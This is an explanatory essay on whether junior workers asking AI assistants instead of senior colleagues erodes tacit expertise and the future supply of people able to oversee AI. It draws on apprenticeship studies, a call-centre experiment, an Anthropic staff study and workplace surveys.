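# When juniors ask AI instead of senior colleagues: effects on expertise and on the future supply of people able to oversee AI

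## Why does it matter whom juniors ask?

People in skilled jobs learn part of their trade from courses and books, and a large part from more experienced colleagues, as when a new engineer or doctor gets stuck and asks someone nearby. Juniors can now take those questions to AI assistants, the chat programs and coding tools that answer technical questions in seconds. Some researchers worry that this could weaken how expertise passes between generations of workers, and that in time too few people will be able to tell when an AI system is wrong. Studies draw the line between juniors and seniors in different places, but here a junior is a worker still building core competence, and a senior is one whom others trust to judge work unaided.

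Suppose a junior engineer at a payments company writes code that resends a request to the bank when the first one times out, and an automated check marks the change as unsafe. A few years ago she would have asked a senior engineer why. Now she pastes the code into an AI assistant, which explains that the bank may have processed the first request before the connection dropped, so a second one could charge the customer twice. The assistant also gives her a corrected version that attaches a unique identifier to each payment so that the bank can ignore duplicates. The explanation is right and the code works, but she had believed that a request that times out was never processed, and she may still believe this about stock orders and database writes. The senior engineer would probably have noticed the belief from the way she asked the question. Because she didn't ask him, he doesn't correct it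 or learn that newcomers on his team tend to hold it.

The worry is that thousands of such exchanges, over a period of years, could keep a junior from becoming a senior, even though any single exchange hardly matters.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Part of what the senior had to offer is tacit knowledge, which its holder cannot fully put into words and others pick up mainly by working alongside that person. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gave the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it. He said the same applies to medical diagnosis, because a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a student who hasn't learned to apply it at the bedside. He argued that instruction helps only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out, and in doing so discovers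 something the teacher could not say. A passage from his book *Personal Knowledge*, which appears in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, adds that an apprentice who watches and copies a master also picks up rules that the master does not know he is following.

Tacit knowledge need not stay tacit. Polanyi allowed that people can often identify parts of a skill and put them into words, as motion studies do for physical skills. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that unwritten expertise is missing from the published text on which AI models train, because scientists acquire it by doing rather than reading. That seems right for something like a team's history with one unreliable bank. It is less obvious for ordinary programming, which produces a vast number of worked examples from which a model might learn patterns that nobody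 stated as rules, much as Polanyi's apprentice does.

### How newcomers become experts

Apprenticeship, in the broad sense, is any arrangement, formal or not, in which a junior learns by doing real work near a more experienced person. The best-known account of it is the 1991 book *Situated Learning* by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning researcher Etienne Wenger, who called it "legitimate peripheral participation". The book's core claim, included in the extracts in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, is that mastery requires newcomers to move toward full participation in what a community of practitioners does. They start with small tasks at the edge of the work and progress to the central ones.

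*Stories from "Situated Learning"*, a selection of passages from the book, describes the West African tailors' shops that Lave studied, where apprentices learn to make each garment in reverse order of production. They begin by attaching buttons and hemming cuffs, then sew the pieces together, and only later cut the cloth. They learn the overall construction by handling nearly finished clothes, and they learn from sewing why the pieces have the shapes they do. The order also keeps serious failures rare. US Navy quartermasters, who plot a ship's position, follow a similar path. Novices start on the depth sounder and the sighting telescopes and work through six positions in the order that readings travel to the chart. The people at the top of the sequence have therefore done the jobs that supply their information. The researcher Edwin Hutchins thought this had important consequences for how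 well the team detects and corrects errors, which is an early argument for having work checked by people who have done it themselves.

The same body of work suggests that juniors can learn a job without asking many questions. Among Mayan midwives in Yucatán, a girl learns by running errands, hearing about difficult births and eventually going along to one, and she rarely asks questions. Lave, in *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice* (1991), concluded that masters usually have little direct effect as teachers but provide access to the work. Her example of failure is a training scheme for butchers in American supermarkets. Managers put apprentices on the meat-wrapping machine, often in a different room from the experienced butchers cutting meat, and some stayed there for years. One apprentice, told to take badly arranged trays back to the cutters, admitted he was scared to go in because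 he knew nothing about cutting meat.

These are detailed descriptions of a few trades, and they do not measure how much skill a worker loses when one part of the arrangement disappears. infed's *Jean Lave, Etienne Wenger and communities of practice* also reports the education scholar Mark Tennant's criticism that Lave and Wenger, in their eagerness to debunk formal education, neglected questions of power, access and public accountability.

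### Redirected questions and removed work

The butchers had colleagues to ask, but the work never reached them. Writers on AI and junior staff often conflate this with the payments engineer's situation, and the two changes need separate treatment.

With redirected questions, the junior takes her difficulties to an AI instead of a senior colleague. She still has to write the code, hit the problem and understand enough of it to describe it, but she loses contact with the senior. With removed work, an AI does the task that a beginner used to do (entry-level automation), so the junior has no problem to ask anyone about. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) discusses removed work and argues that the tasks juniors learn from are the ones organisations are most likely to hand to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs on their own. If companies automate all of them, juniors miss the experience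 that builds strategic judgement, and the future workforce is less ready to oversee AI.

A regular hour with a mentor might repair much of the damage from redirected questions but do almost nothing about removed work. Reserving some bugs for beginners would help with removed work but leave the senior as uninformed as before. Evidence for one change is also poor evidence for the other. For example, a survey of whom developers consult cannot show whether firms still give juniors real tasks. In practice, a single exchange can both redirect a question and remove work, as when the payments engineer got an explanation and finished code in the same reply. If she had asked only for a hint, she would still have done the work herself.

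### Losing a skill and never having it

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review for doctors who supervise trainees, distinguishes two kinds of harm. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, here through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. Deskilling is mainly a danger for today's seniors and never-skilling for juniors. The review lists both alongside automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and to miss problems it does not flag.

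Never-skilling is hard to detect. *AI In Dental Education*, a 2026 commentary, defines a never-skilled graduate as someone who completed training without developing independent clinical reasoning because AI repeatedly did that reasoning for them. Such a graduate may perform very well with AI, so an exam that permits AI will not reveal the problem. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) makes the equivalent point about companies, where the gap can go unnoticed until a new problem requires judgement that nobody there ever had to develop. Never-skilling is also harder to remedy than deskilling, because a deskilled expert can practise again with some memory of what good work looked like, while a never-skilled person has to start from the beginning, possibly after the people who could have helped have retired.

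An older form of this worry comes from industrial automation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at process plants and aircraft cockpits where engineers had automated the routine control and left a human to watch the machine and take over when it failed. She argued that skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, and will have to take over when something is wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. After about half an hour, people also cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how the operator can judge those decisions. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated systems of the day were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of former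 manual operators who now monitored them, which later operators could not be expected to have. This is an early description of never-skilling. She recommended hands-on practice and simulators, while admitting that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. She drew on studies of control rooms, where an operator usually has a target value to compare with the dial, whereas a person reviewing an AI-written legal argument or research plan often has no such value.

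### Who oversees AI

Human oversight means people monitoring AI systems or judging their output, with the power to correct or stop them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and override or halt the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties for high-risk systems now take effect in December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another. Oversight under both articles depends on competent people being available to hire or assign.

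Competence is only part of what an overseer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposed four conditions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates more plainly: an overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and want to do the job properly. The worry about juniors concerns the second condition, knowledge. A manager can give someone the authority to stop a system in one email, but that person may need ten years to learn when to use it.

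Three groups of people oversee AI, and a shortage of experts would affect each differently. The largest group is professionals who review AI output in their daily work, such as engineers who read AI-written code before it goes live. Each of them catches errors in the case at hand. A second group, specialists who grade AI answers, helps developers train and test their models. A developer needs far fewer of them and can recruit worldwide, but a mistake they share can end up in a product with millions of users. The third group, safety evaluators and regulators, examines whole systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and their findings can decide whether a system goes into use. Graders and evaluators often learn their subject as practitioners first. Someone who scores answers about heart disease, for example, probably learned cardiology on a ward. A fall in the number of juniors would therefore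 affect these two groups only after a delay. Even then, oversight need not fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that it can be spread over several people and organisations, so no single person has to know everything.

### The argument in four links

Put together, the worry is a chain:

1. Questions move from senior colleagues to AI.
2. Less tacit knowledge passes from seniors to juniors.
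3. Fewer juniors become experts.
4. Too few people remain who can judge advanced AI.

Several recent papers predict extreme losses of expertise. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) warns of a generation that can operate the tools of science but cannot question them, and *Agentic AI Scientists* predicts that if research is offloaded wholesale to AI, it will eventually stop producing human experts. Both are forecasts that start from AI taking over the work itself, so they lend little support to the claim that asking AI instead of senior colleagues would by itself have the same result.

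Any of the links can fail even if the others hold. For example, juniors may ask AI questions they would never have asked a senior. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study of trainee family doctors in Germany, found that AI appealed to trainees partly because they had few chances to consult a colleague on the spot. A common approach was to form a diagnosis first and then use AI to challenge it. Without AI, these trainees might have used a search engine or asked nobody.

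Even if juniors do take their questions to AI, they may still pick up tacit knowledge in other ways. The midwives learned by being present, and a junior who sits in on design meetings may absorb a good deal without asking anything. And if juniors take the trivial questions to AI and save the hard ones for senior colleagues, those colleagues might end up teaching more.

Less contact with seniors need not mean fewer experts, because juniors might make up the loss through deliberate practice or with AI as a tutor. Even if fewer juniors become experts, a profession that needs only one strong reviewer for every twenty juniors can still have enough reviewers. The number of experts could also fall because employers stop hiring beginners, even where juniors still ask seniors for help.

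Whether there are "too few" experts depends on how many are needed to oversee AI. Scalable oversight might reduce that number, using methods, usually AI-assisted, that let people supervise AI on work they could not judge alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) accepts that such methods can amplify oversight but notes that nobody has shown they scale indefinitely. It also cites the researcher Ben Green, who surveyed 41 government policies mandating human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies require. If he is right, some oversight would fail even with plenty of experts.

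A chain of plausible steps is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the four links has a 70 per cent chance of holding, assuming the ones before it do, the whole chain has about a 24 per cent chance. But the effect of removing work from juniors starts at the third link, so a reader who doubts that juniors have stopped asking their colleagues still has reason to worry about where the next experts will come from.

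## What does a junior learn by asking a senior colleague?

Suppose the payments engineer instead asks the senior engineer why the automated check rejects her code. Before answering, he asks what she thinks happened to the request that timed out. She says the bank never received it. He tells her she can't know that, and that her real problem is how to find out whether a payment went through.

He then shows her how he would investigate. He skips the code and opens the log of the bank's late replies, because in his experience this bank usually takes the money and then fails to confirm it. She sees where an experienced person looks first and how much he ignores. He mentions that the team never resends payments to this bank around midnight, when the bank reconciles its accounts. Everyone on the team follows this rule, but nobody has written it down. He also warns her not to clear stuck payments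 by hand, because a colleague once did and refunded several hundred customers twice.

The senior also learns from the conversation how far he can trust the junior. She understood his explanation quickly but started from a dangerous assumption, so he lets her finish the fix and asks to see it before it goes live. His judgment also determines what work she gets next, and therefore what she learns.

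In many real exchanges, the junior learns none of this. For example, a busy senior might say "use the other function" and turn back to his screen. Some of the most detailed evidence on how much people usually learn from such exchanges comes from studies of people who built lasers and repaired photocopiers.

### Lasers and photocopiers

In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins tracked down seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new kind of gas laser called the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in early 1970, and much was soon written about it. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that several of the people he spoke to had tried to get one working from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in someone who had worked at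 one.

Collins later gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, and a circuit diagram shows what the capacitor connects to but not how far away it should be. People who worked from the diagram naturally put it on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, which gave it too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current), and the laser would not fire. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, and could do so without knowing why the distance mattered.

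Attempts to build the laser after a visit often failed and were followed by more visits and calls. Collins thought this inevitable, because the experts did not fully understand their own device. One told him he had four theories of how it worked, which contradicted each other. Experts also passed on mistakes. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the first British group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its peers.

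Some of this know-how could have been written down. Physicists left details out of their articles on purpose, as a member of the Canadian laboratory admitted. Other know-how is tacit only until somebody tries to copy the work and fails. The length of a wire, for example, is easy to write down once somebody knows that it matters. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) revisit Collins's claims by observing psychologists who repeat earlier experiments. They describe how these attempts push researchers to reflect on the role of unwritten skill and experience.

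The way the physicists kept secrets may be the detail most relevant to juniors. Nobody refused a visit outright, but some hosts answered every question truthfully and volunteered nothing. This protected their secrets because the visitor did not know what to ask. A newcomer is in the same position with any source that answers only the questions it is asked. In the imagined conversation above, nearly everything useful was something the engineer had not asked for.

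The photocopier study concerns people with much more reason to help each other. In the 1980s the anthropologist Julian Orr followed the technicians who serviced Xerox's large office copiers. Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, drew on such workplace studies to argue that the work people actually do usually differs fundamentally from the work manuals describe. Doty (2003), in *Transforming Capabilities*, reprints their account of one of Orr's cases. A technician faced a machine whose error codes did not match the way it crashed. Neither the manual nor his own experience covered the problem, so he called in a specialist, who was equally baffled. They talked from morning into the afternoon, comparing what the machine did with faults they remembered, until they found an explanation that fitted and could repair the machine.

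The technician spent a day working beside the specialist, who had no answer to give but knew how to proceed without one, and both came away knowing more. Orr's explanation, which Brand quotes in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, is that most hard diagnoses came from reinterpreting facts the technicians already had, and that a second person makes new interpretations easier to try.

Technicians then told each other about such cases. In one story that Brand reproduces, Xerox had improved a circuit board so that it no longer burned out when a part called the dicorotron shorted. Instead, the machine crashed and displayed an error code for a blown circuit breaker. The manual's list of parts to replace for that code did not include the dicorotron. If a technician ran the machine until it failed enough times, a second code occasionally appeared, and the manual's page for that code led straight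 to the fault. The storyteller and a colleague had spent four hours finding this out, but technicians who heard the story knew to ignore the manual's advice for the first code.

The team also learned from the stories who was good at the job. Technicians normally worked alone, so others knew how skilled they were only if they described what they had done. This is the closest either study comes to the senior engineer's growing sense of how far to trust his junior. Still, Orr mostly watched experienced people talk to one another, and Collins compared laboratories, not individuals at different stages of a career. Neither measured how much anyone improved. Once someone has told the dicorotron story, a company could also write it down and put it in a database.

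### An experiment in getting people to ask

Researchers cannot tell from observation alone whether conversation makes people better at their jobs or good workers simply talk more, so they need to change who talks to whom. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that did this at an American company whose agents sell television, phone and internet services to callers. The company routes calls to agents at random within each division, so differences in revenue per call mostly reflect the agent. An agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48 per cent more per call than one at the 25th.

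For four weeks in the summer of 2017 the researchers gave each of 653 agents a randomly chosen partner. They sorted the agents into four groups by drawing lots among their 52 managers:

- In the meetings group, each agent filled in a worksheet about recent difficulties on calls, talked it through with the partner and wrote down the partner's advice. Pairs who did this could have a free lunch together later in the week.
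- In the incentives group, pairs competed for weekly prizes worth about $50, which went to those who most improved their joint revenue per call.
- A combined group had both the meetings and the prizes.
- A control group had partners and saw their joint scores on public display, but had neither meetings nor prizes.

A further 83 agents in an office 600 miles away knew nothing about the experiment and served as a second comparison.

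Revenue per call rose by 24 per cent in the meetings group and by 13 per cent in the incentives group. When the prizes stopped, the incentives group fell back to the controls' level. Twenty weeks later, agents who had held meetings, with or without prizes, were still selling between 18 and 21 per cent more than the controls. The version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* reports the gain from meetings more cautiously, as "exceeding 15%". Either gain is large for an intervention as small as a few worksheets and sandwiches. The estimates barely changed when the researchers counted only agents who stayed, so the gain did not come from weak agents leaving.

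The persistence of the gains suggests that agents learned something, since knowledge tends to last longer than extra effort. The gains also depended on the partner, who was assigned at random. In the months after the meetings ended, below-median sellers who had met an above-median partner brought in $21.55 more per call, compared with $7.89 more for those who had met another below-median seller. The larger gain closed about four-fifths of the original $26.43 gap between below-median and above-median sellers. The worksheets may have made agents think harder about their own calls, but that alone would not explain why the partner mattered.

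Most of the worksheets recorded specific advice, such as holding back discounts until the caller has revealed what they need, or quoting the full price before the special offer. Others recorded only encouragement ("stay positive"). Agents whose worksheets recorded specific advice kept larger gains, but Sandvik and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory because the advice was not randomly assigned.

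This is strong evidence that talking to a capable colleague can teach people something that lasts, but weaker evidence about juniors learning from seniors, because the partners were random coworkers and an above-median seller may have been in the job for only a few months. Bounds (2020), a writer on knowledge management, also notes that the researchers were cautious about generalising beyond sales. A bigger problem for the worry about tacit knowledge is that the recorded advice was explicit. A company could give everyone advice like "Quote the full price first" through a manual or an AI tool. Agents may also have exchanged subtler knowledge that they did not write down, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

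### The questions nobody asked

The size of those gains also shows how badly the ordinary arrangement worked. The agents shared offices with people who knew how to sell more, and 93 per cent of those surveyed could name three of the top sellers in their division and location. They expected help from these people to raise their sales, but they didn't ask for it, and so each gave up $35 to $43 a week in commission.

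When Sandvik and colleagues looked into why agents did not ask skilled colleagues for help, interviews pointed to embarrassment. One agent spoke of an "intimidation factor", and another said she would never have had the courage to approach the skilled colleague she drew as a partner. Left to themselves, most agents took their questions to whoever was in the next seat. Unwillingness among good sellers did not seem to be the main obstacle, since prizes that gave them a motive to help produced no lasting gain. Distance and unfamiliarity did not explain it either, since agents gained about as much from partners on other teams as from partners on their own. In Tulane University's *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?*, Sandvik concluded that shared space is not always enough and that managers have to arrange the exchange.

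The finding about unfamiliar partners seems to conflict with a 1994 study by Gabriel Szulanski, which Doty cites. In that study, the strength of the relationship between source and recipient was among the best predictors of whether a good practice spread inside a company. Both findings can be right, because a relationship may matter mostly by making people willing to start the conversation. If so, a worksheet and a free lunch can replace it.

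Helping also takes up the helper's time, and how much this matters depends on the work. Call-centre agents had idle time between calls, and strong sellers who spent their meetings with weak ones sold no less than before, though they gained nothing either. Expert laboratories were more disrupted. The British government laboratory that helped most of the others became less accessible as enquiries piled up, and one of the laser's inventors told Collins that demands for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development programme for a year. At Xerox, many people at headquarters read Orr's study as proof of how much company time the technicians wasted by chatting. The chat was valuable, but it did take up time that customers were paying for.

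Some colleagues are also not worth asking. In the call centre, 93 per cent of the strong sellers had given at least one piece of specific advice that their partner wrote down, compared with 74 per cent of the weak ones. Being good at the job doesn't make someone a good teacher, either, though a junior may still learn by sitting beside a senior who explains badly. Brown and Duguid open *Stolen Knowledge* (1996) with Rabindranath Tagore's memory of a great musician who came to stay and insisted on teaching him. Tagore learned nothing from the lessons but picked up some knowledge by being around the man.

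### What changes when the alternative is AI

In all of these studies, the alternative to asking a colleague was a manual, a journal article or no help at all. Unlike these, an AI assistant can answer follow-up questions. It might have told a physicist in 1971 to shorten the wire, provided that somebody had recorded the fact where the assistant could find it. So although written sources failed in Collins's study, this doesn't prove that AI would fail in the same way.

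In the call-centre experiment, Sandvik and colleagues added conversations for people who had been having too few, and measured the gain. They did not measure the loss from taking conversations away, which is the concern here. The loss from redirecting a junior's questions to AI could be much smaller than 24 per cent if most of them are routine, or larger if asking routine questions is how she gets to know the senior well enough to ask a hard one. If embarrassment would have kept her from asking at all, then asking an AI assistant in private doesn't replace a conversation with her senior colleague. AI tools have also spread good practice among call-centre agents.

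An AI assistant can replace some parts of the imagined conversation more easily than others. It can correct a badly framed question if its makers design it to ask what the user believes before answering. It can suggest where to look first. It can supply the midnight rule and the story of the double refunds only if someone wrote them down and gave it access. It may estimate the junior's ability from what she types, but the senior engineer, who decides what she works on next, doesn't see that estimate unless the company shows it to him.

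---

This note is for the editor and isn't part of the section. I left out Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, although the brief asks for it. The researcher marked that page "CHECK BEFORE USE" because the tool refused another copy of the paper as "not to be used", and I couldn't do that check. If you clear the paper, its evidence on code feedback and seniors' output belongs after the call-centre experiment.

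## Are questions moving from colleagues to AI?

How much juniors lose depends first on whether they have stopped asking their colleagues. The most detailed account of such a change is *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), in which the developer of the Claude models studied its own staff. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool.

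Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. The most common daily uses were fixing errors (55 per cent of respondents) and understanding existing code (42 per cent), both of which a newcomer would once have asked a colleague about. In the interviews, people said they now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee said that "like 80-90%" of questions now went to Claude.

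This person's colleagues may have lost far fewer than 80 to 90 per cent of the questions they used to get, because the same employee also reported asking far more questions than before. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks fifty in all. If 80 to 90 per cent go to Claude, colleagues still get five to ten, so they may have lost half of the questions or none. Another employee described a clearer fall, saying that Claude had cut their dependence on the team by 80 per cent and that they still took the crucial remaining 20 per cent to the team.

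About half of the interviewees said that their team collaborated as before. Others worked more with Claude than with any colleague, and some were glad not to take up other people's time. One disliked how often colleagues now responded to their questions with "have you asked Claude?" Thomas Weinandy, an economist quoted in Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier*, said he feels a little annoyed when someone asks him a simple question that a quick search could have answered. If many seniors come to feel this way, the embarrassment that kept call-centre agents from approaching their best-selling colleagues could get worse, because a junior would also have to decide whether her question is worth a colleague's time.

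One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but added that they "definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster". The remark is useful because the engineer credits the change with a benefit despite regretting it. But it is one person's impression, and a senior who hears fewer questions has less evidence of how much juniors are learning. The payments engineer's colleague, for example, would see her code working sooner and might well conclude that she was learning faster, without discovering what she still believed about requests that time out.

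### The paradox of supervision

Some staff worried more about losing the ability to check Claude than about losing touch with colleagues. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may fade when people rely on it too much. Bainbridge described the same problem among plant operators.

A security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a very talented junior might suggest. Recognising the danger took experience. A senior colleague said they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had developed by writing software the hard way. Earlier in their career, they said, they would have needed deliberate effort to keep improving instead of blindly accepting the output. A third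 employee worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to work without it.

The usage records suggest that people were intervening less often. Between February and August 2025, the average length of the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input in a transcript rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Claude was also taking on harder tasks. But more than half of the survey respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so most still expected to check what Claude produced.

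Not everyone thought this was a problem. One engineer admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed. Another rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that programming will someday return to the way it was before AI. That is a fair answer to the worry about having to write code by hand again, but it does not address the security engineer's case, where the skill was needed because Claude was writing the code. Some staff had begun occasionally doing tasks without Claude to stay sharp. The study did not test anyone's ability to find errors, so the paradox is a plausible worry among people well placed to notice it, and its size is unknown.

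The study has other limits, most of which Anthropic lists itself. Of the 132 responses, 68 came from open invitations on internal chat channels and 64 from 207 people whom the researchers messaged directly. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to take part. Participants also gave their opinions of their employer's product under their own names, and the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins with a field for the respondent's name. None of its 24 questions is about going to colleagues for help, so the study's findings on that subject, including the "about half" who saw no change, come entirely from the interviews. The questionnaire does include a question on years of experience, but the published findings on collaboration do not separate juniors from seniors.

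The staff were also early adopters with unusually good access to AI, and the models they used, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now old. Anthropic said it expected to share more concrete plans in 2026 for responding to these changes. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduces what appears to be the closest follow-up, a survey launched in April 2026 on how people see AI changing their work and opportunities. The survey does not repeat the staff study.

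### Why other surveys disagree

Surveys of other workplaces have produced figures from one in seven to four in five. The largest, by MyIQ, covered over 22,000 employees in ten regions in June and July 2026. According to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74 per cent of regular AI users now asked a chatbot questions they would previously have asked a colleague. Some 59 per cent asked colleagues for second opinions less often, and 46 per cent said they knew less about how their colleagues think and approach problems, which is the finding closest to the worry about tacit knowledge.

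MyIQ offers intelligence assessment and cognitive training, so it stands to gain if people fear that chatbots are doing their thinking for them. Its survey findings show only that employees associate AI with weaker relationships at work. The company does warn in its report that they do not establish that AI is the cause.

ELMO Software, which sells software to HR departments, asked 1,068 Australian employees about their habits in the first half of 2026. Dobson (2026), in *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?*, reports that only one in seven turned to AI for work advice before a manager or colleague, while 42 per cent went to a person first and 44 per cent said it depended on the task. By contrast, Clarify Capital, a business lender, surveyed 329 Americans. Baynes, in *I Asked AI Before My Boss*, reports that 80 per cent of the knowledge workers among them had used AI before asking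 a coworker or manager for help.

Much of the disagreement between these figures comes from the wording. Someone who uses AI regularly, asks it about spreadsheet formulas and takes all her other questions to her team could be counted in Clarify's 80 per cent and MyIQ's 74 per cent, but not in ELMO's one in seven.

MyIQ's percentage also leaves out people who do not use AI regularly. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees and found that just over 27 per cent were frequent users by early 2026, with another 21 per cent using AI occasionally. If 74 per cent of the frequent users had moved some questions to AI, they would make up about a fifth of all employees, or a little over a third if occasional users had done so at the same rate. These estimates are rough because MyIQ surveyed several regions and may have defined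 regular use differently, but they make the gap between MyIQ and ELMO look much smaller.

The survey with the strongest sampling, Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), measured whether tasks, rather than questions, had moved from other people to AI. Its respondents were 1,106 employed adults from a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by randomly selecting addresses. In July 2026, 20 per cent of them said that AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

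### Technical questions and questions of context

*From Disruptions to Discussions*, a 2026 study of software developers by Marie Salomon and colleagues, gives a better idea of which questions move to AI. The researchers followed 30 professional developers for 5 to 12 working days, collected 834 short responses during and at the end of the day, and interviewed 22 of the developers. They then surveyed 131 others to see whether the patterns held more widely. This account of their methods comes from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's summary, *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?*

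Of the 131 respondents, 51 per cent said they now asked AI for technical help they would once have sought from a person. They used it for questions such as how to implement an algorithm (71 per cent) or how to break down a task (60 per cent). They went to colleagues to clarify business rules or requirements (65 per cent) and to find out how the team had done something before (50 per cent). Developers also valued colleagues for offering several points of view, whereas AI tended to give one consolidated answer. They still wanted mentorship and company.

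An engineer in the Anthropic study said one reason for this division was that he had a lot of information about his team's code that Claude would not have by default, and explaining it could take longer than doing the task. The gap is partly due to limits on what the AI can read, so if a company connects its assistant to years of messages, design documents and incident reports, some questions about how the team did things before could move to AI as well. Questions that only a person can settle, such as what a customer wants, seem more likely to stay with people.

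Even if juniors take only routine questions to AI, they may miss some of their team's unwritten knowledge, because the topic of a question does not determine what the answer will contain. The payments engineer learned of her team's midnight rule by asking a technical question about the automated check. Under the division that Salomon and colleagues found, questions like hers go to AI.

Embarrassment mattered a great deal in the call centre, and it also affects where developers take their questions. In the survey, 62 per cent found it easier to ask AI because they did not fear looking foolish. Some of those questions would otherwise have gone to a search engine or to nobody, as with the trainee doctors in Germany. But the 51 per cent described help they used to get from people, so at least some questions have moved from people to AI.

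*Transforming Software Development with Generative AI*, a 2024 interview study, reported that developers were already asking AI instead of co-workers. But several interviewees had also begun sharing more knowledge with each other about how to use AI.

There is also evidence against a large change. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of developers, found that AI use had left team communication largely unchanged, with little or no reduction in meetings and email. About three-quarters of frequent AI users did not report fewer interruptions. Similarly, only 28 per cent of Salomon and colleagues' respondents agreed that interruptions had dropped. If colleagues had mostly stopped asking each other questions, more people should have noticed fewer interruptions. But juniors could stop asking the person next to them why something broke without any change in the team's meetings or email.

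### Evidence from recorded behaviour

People can fail to notice changes in their own habits. JetBrains' *AI tool switching is stealth friction* (2026) describes a study that logged 800 developers' work over two years. Developers who used AI switched between windows increasingly often, while non-users showed no such trend. Yet 74 per cent of the AI users who answered a survey had not noticed any increase in their switching. JetBrains sells programming tools, and switching windows is not the same as asking for help. But people estimating how often they consulted a colleague three years ago could easily be just as wrong.

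The clearest records of people asking fewer questions come from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared it with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 per cent relative to these sites. A general loss of interest in such forums is therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

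Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but no sign of one in Reddit communities on similar subjects. They suggested that stronger social ties protected the Reddit communities. If they are right, Stack Overflow is a poor guide to what happens in offices, where people know each other and have reasons to talk besides getting an answer.

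Burtch and colleagues found the decline concentrated among newer users, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts. Neither result settles what juniors do at work, because a new user can be a senior engineer.

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, came closer to recording how people work together. They studied open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, gave its AI coding tool Copilot free to leading developers on the most popular ones. The researchers compared developers who just qualified with those who just missed out, since the two groups were probably similar in most other ways. Access to Copilot raised the share of developers' activity spent on coding by about 12 per cent and lowered the share spent on project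 management by about 25 per cent. Developers also did more of their work alone.

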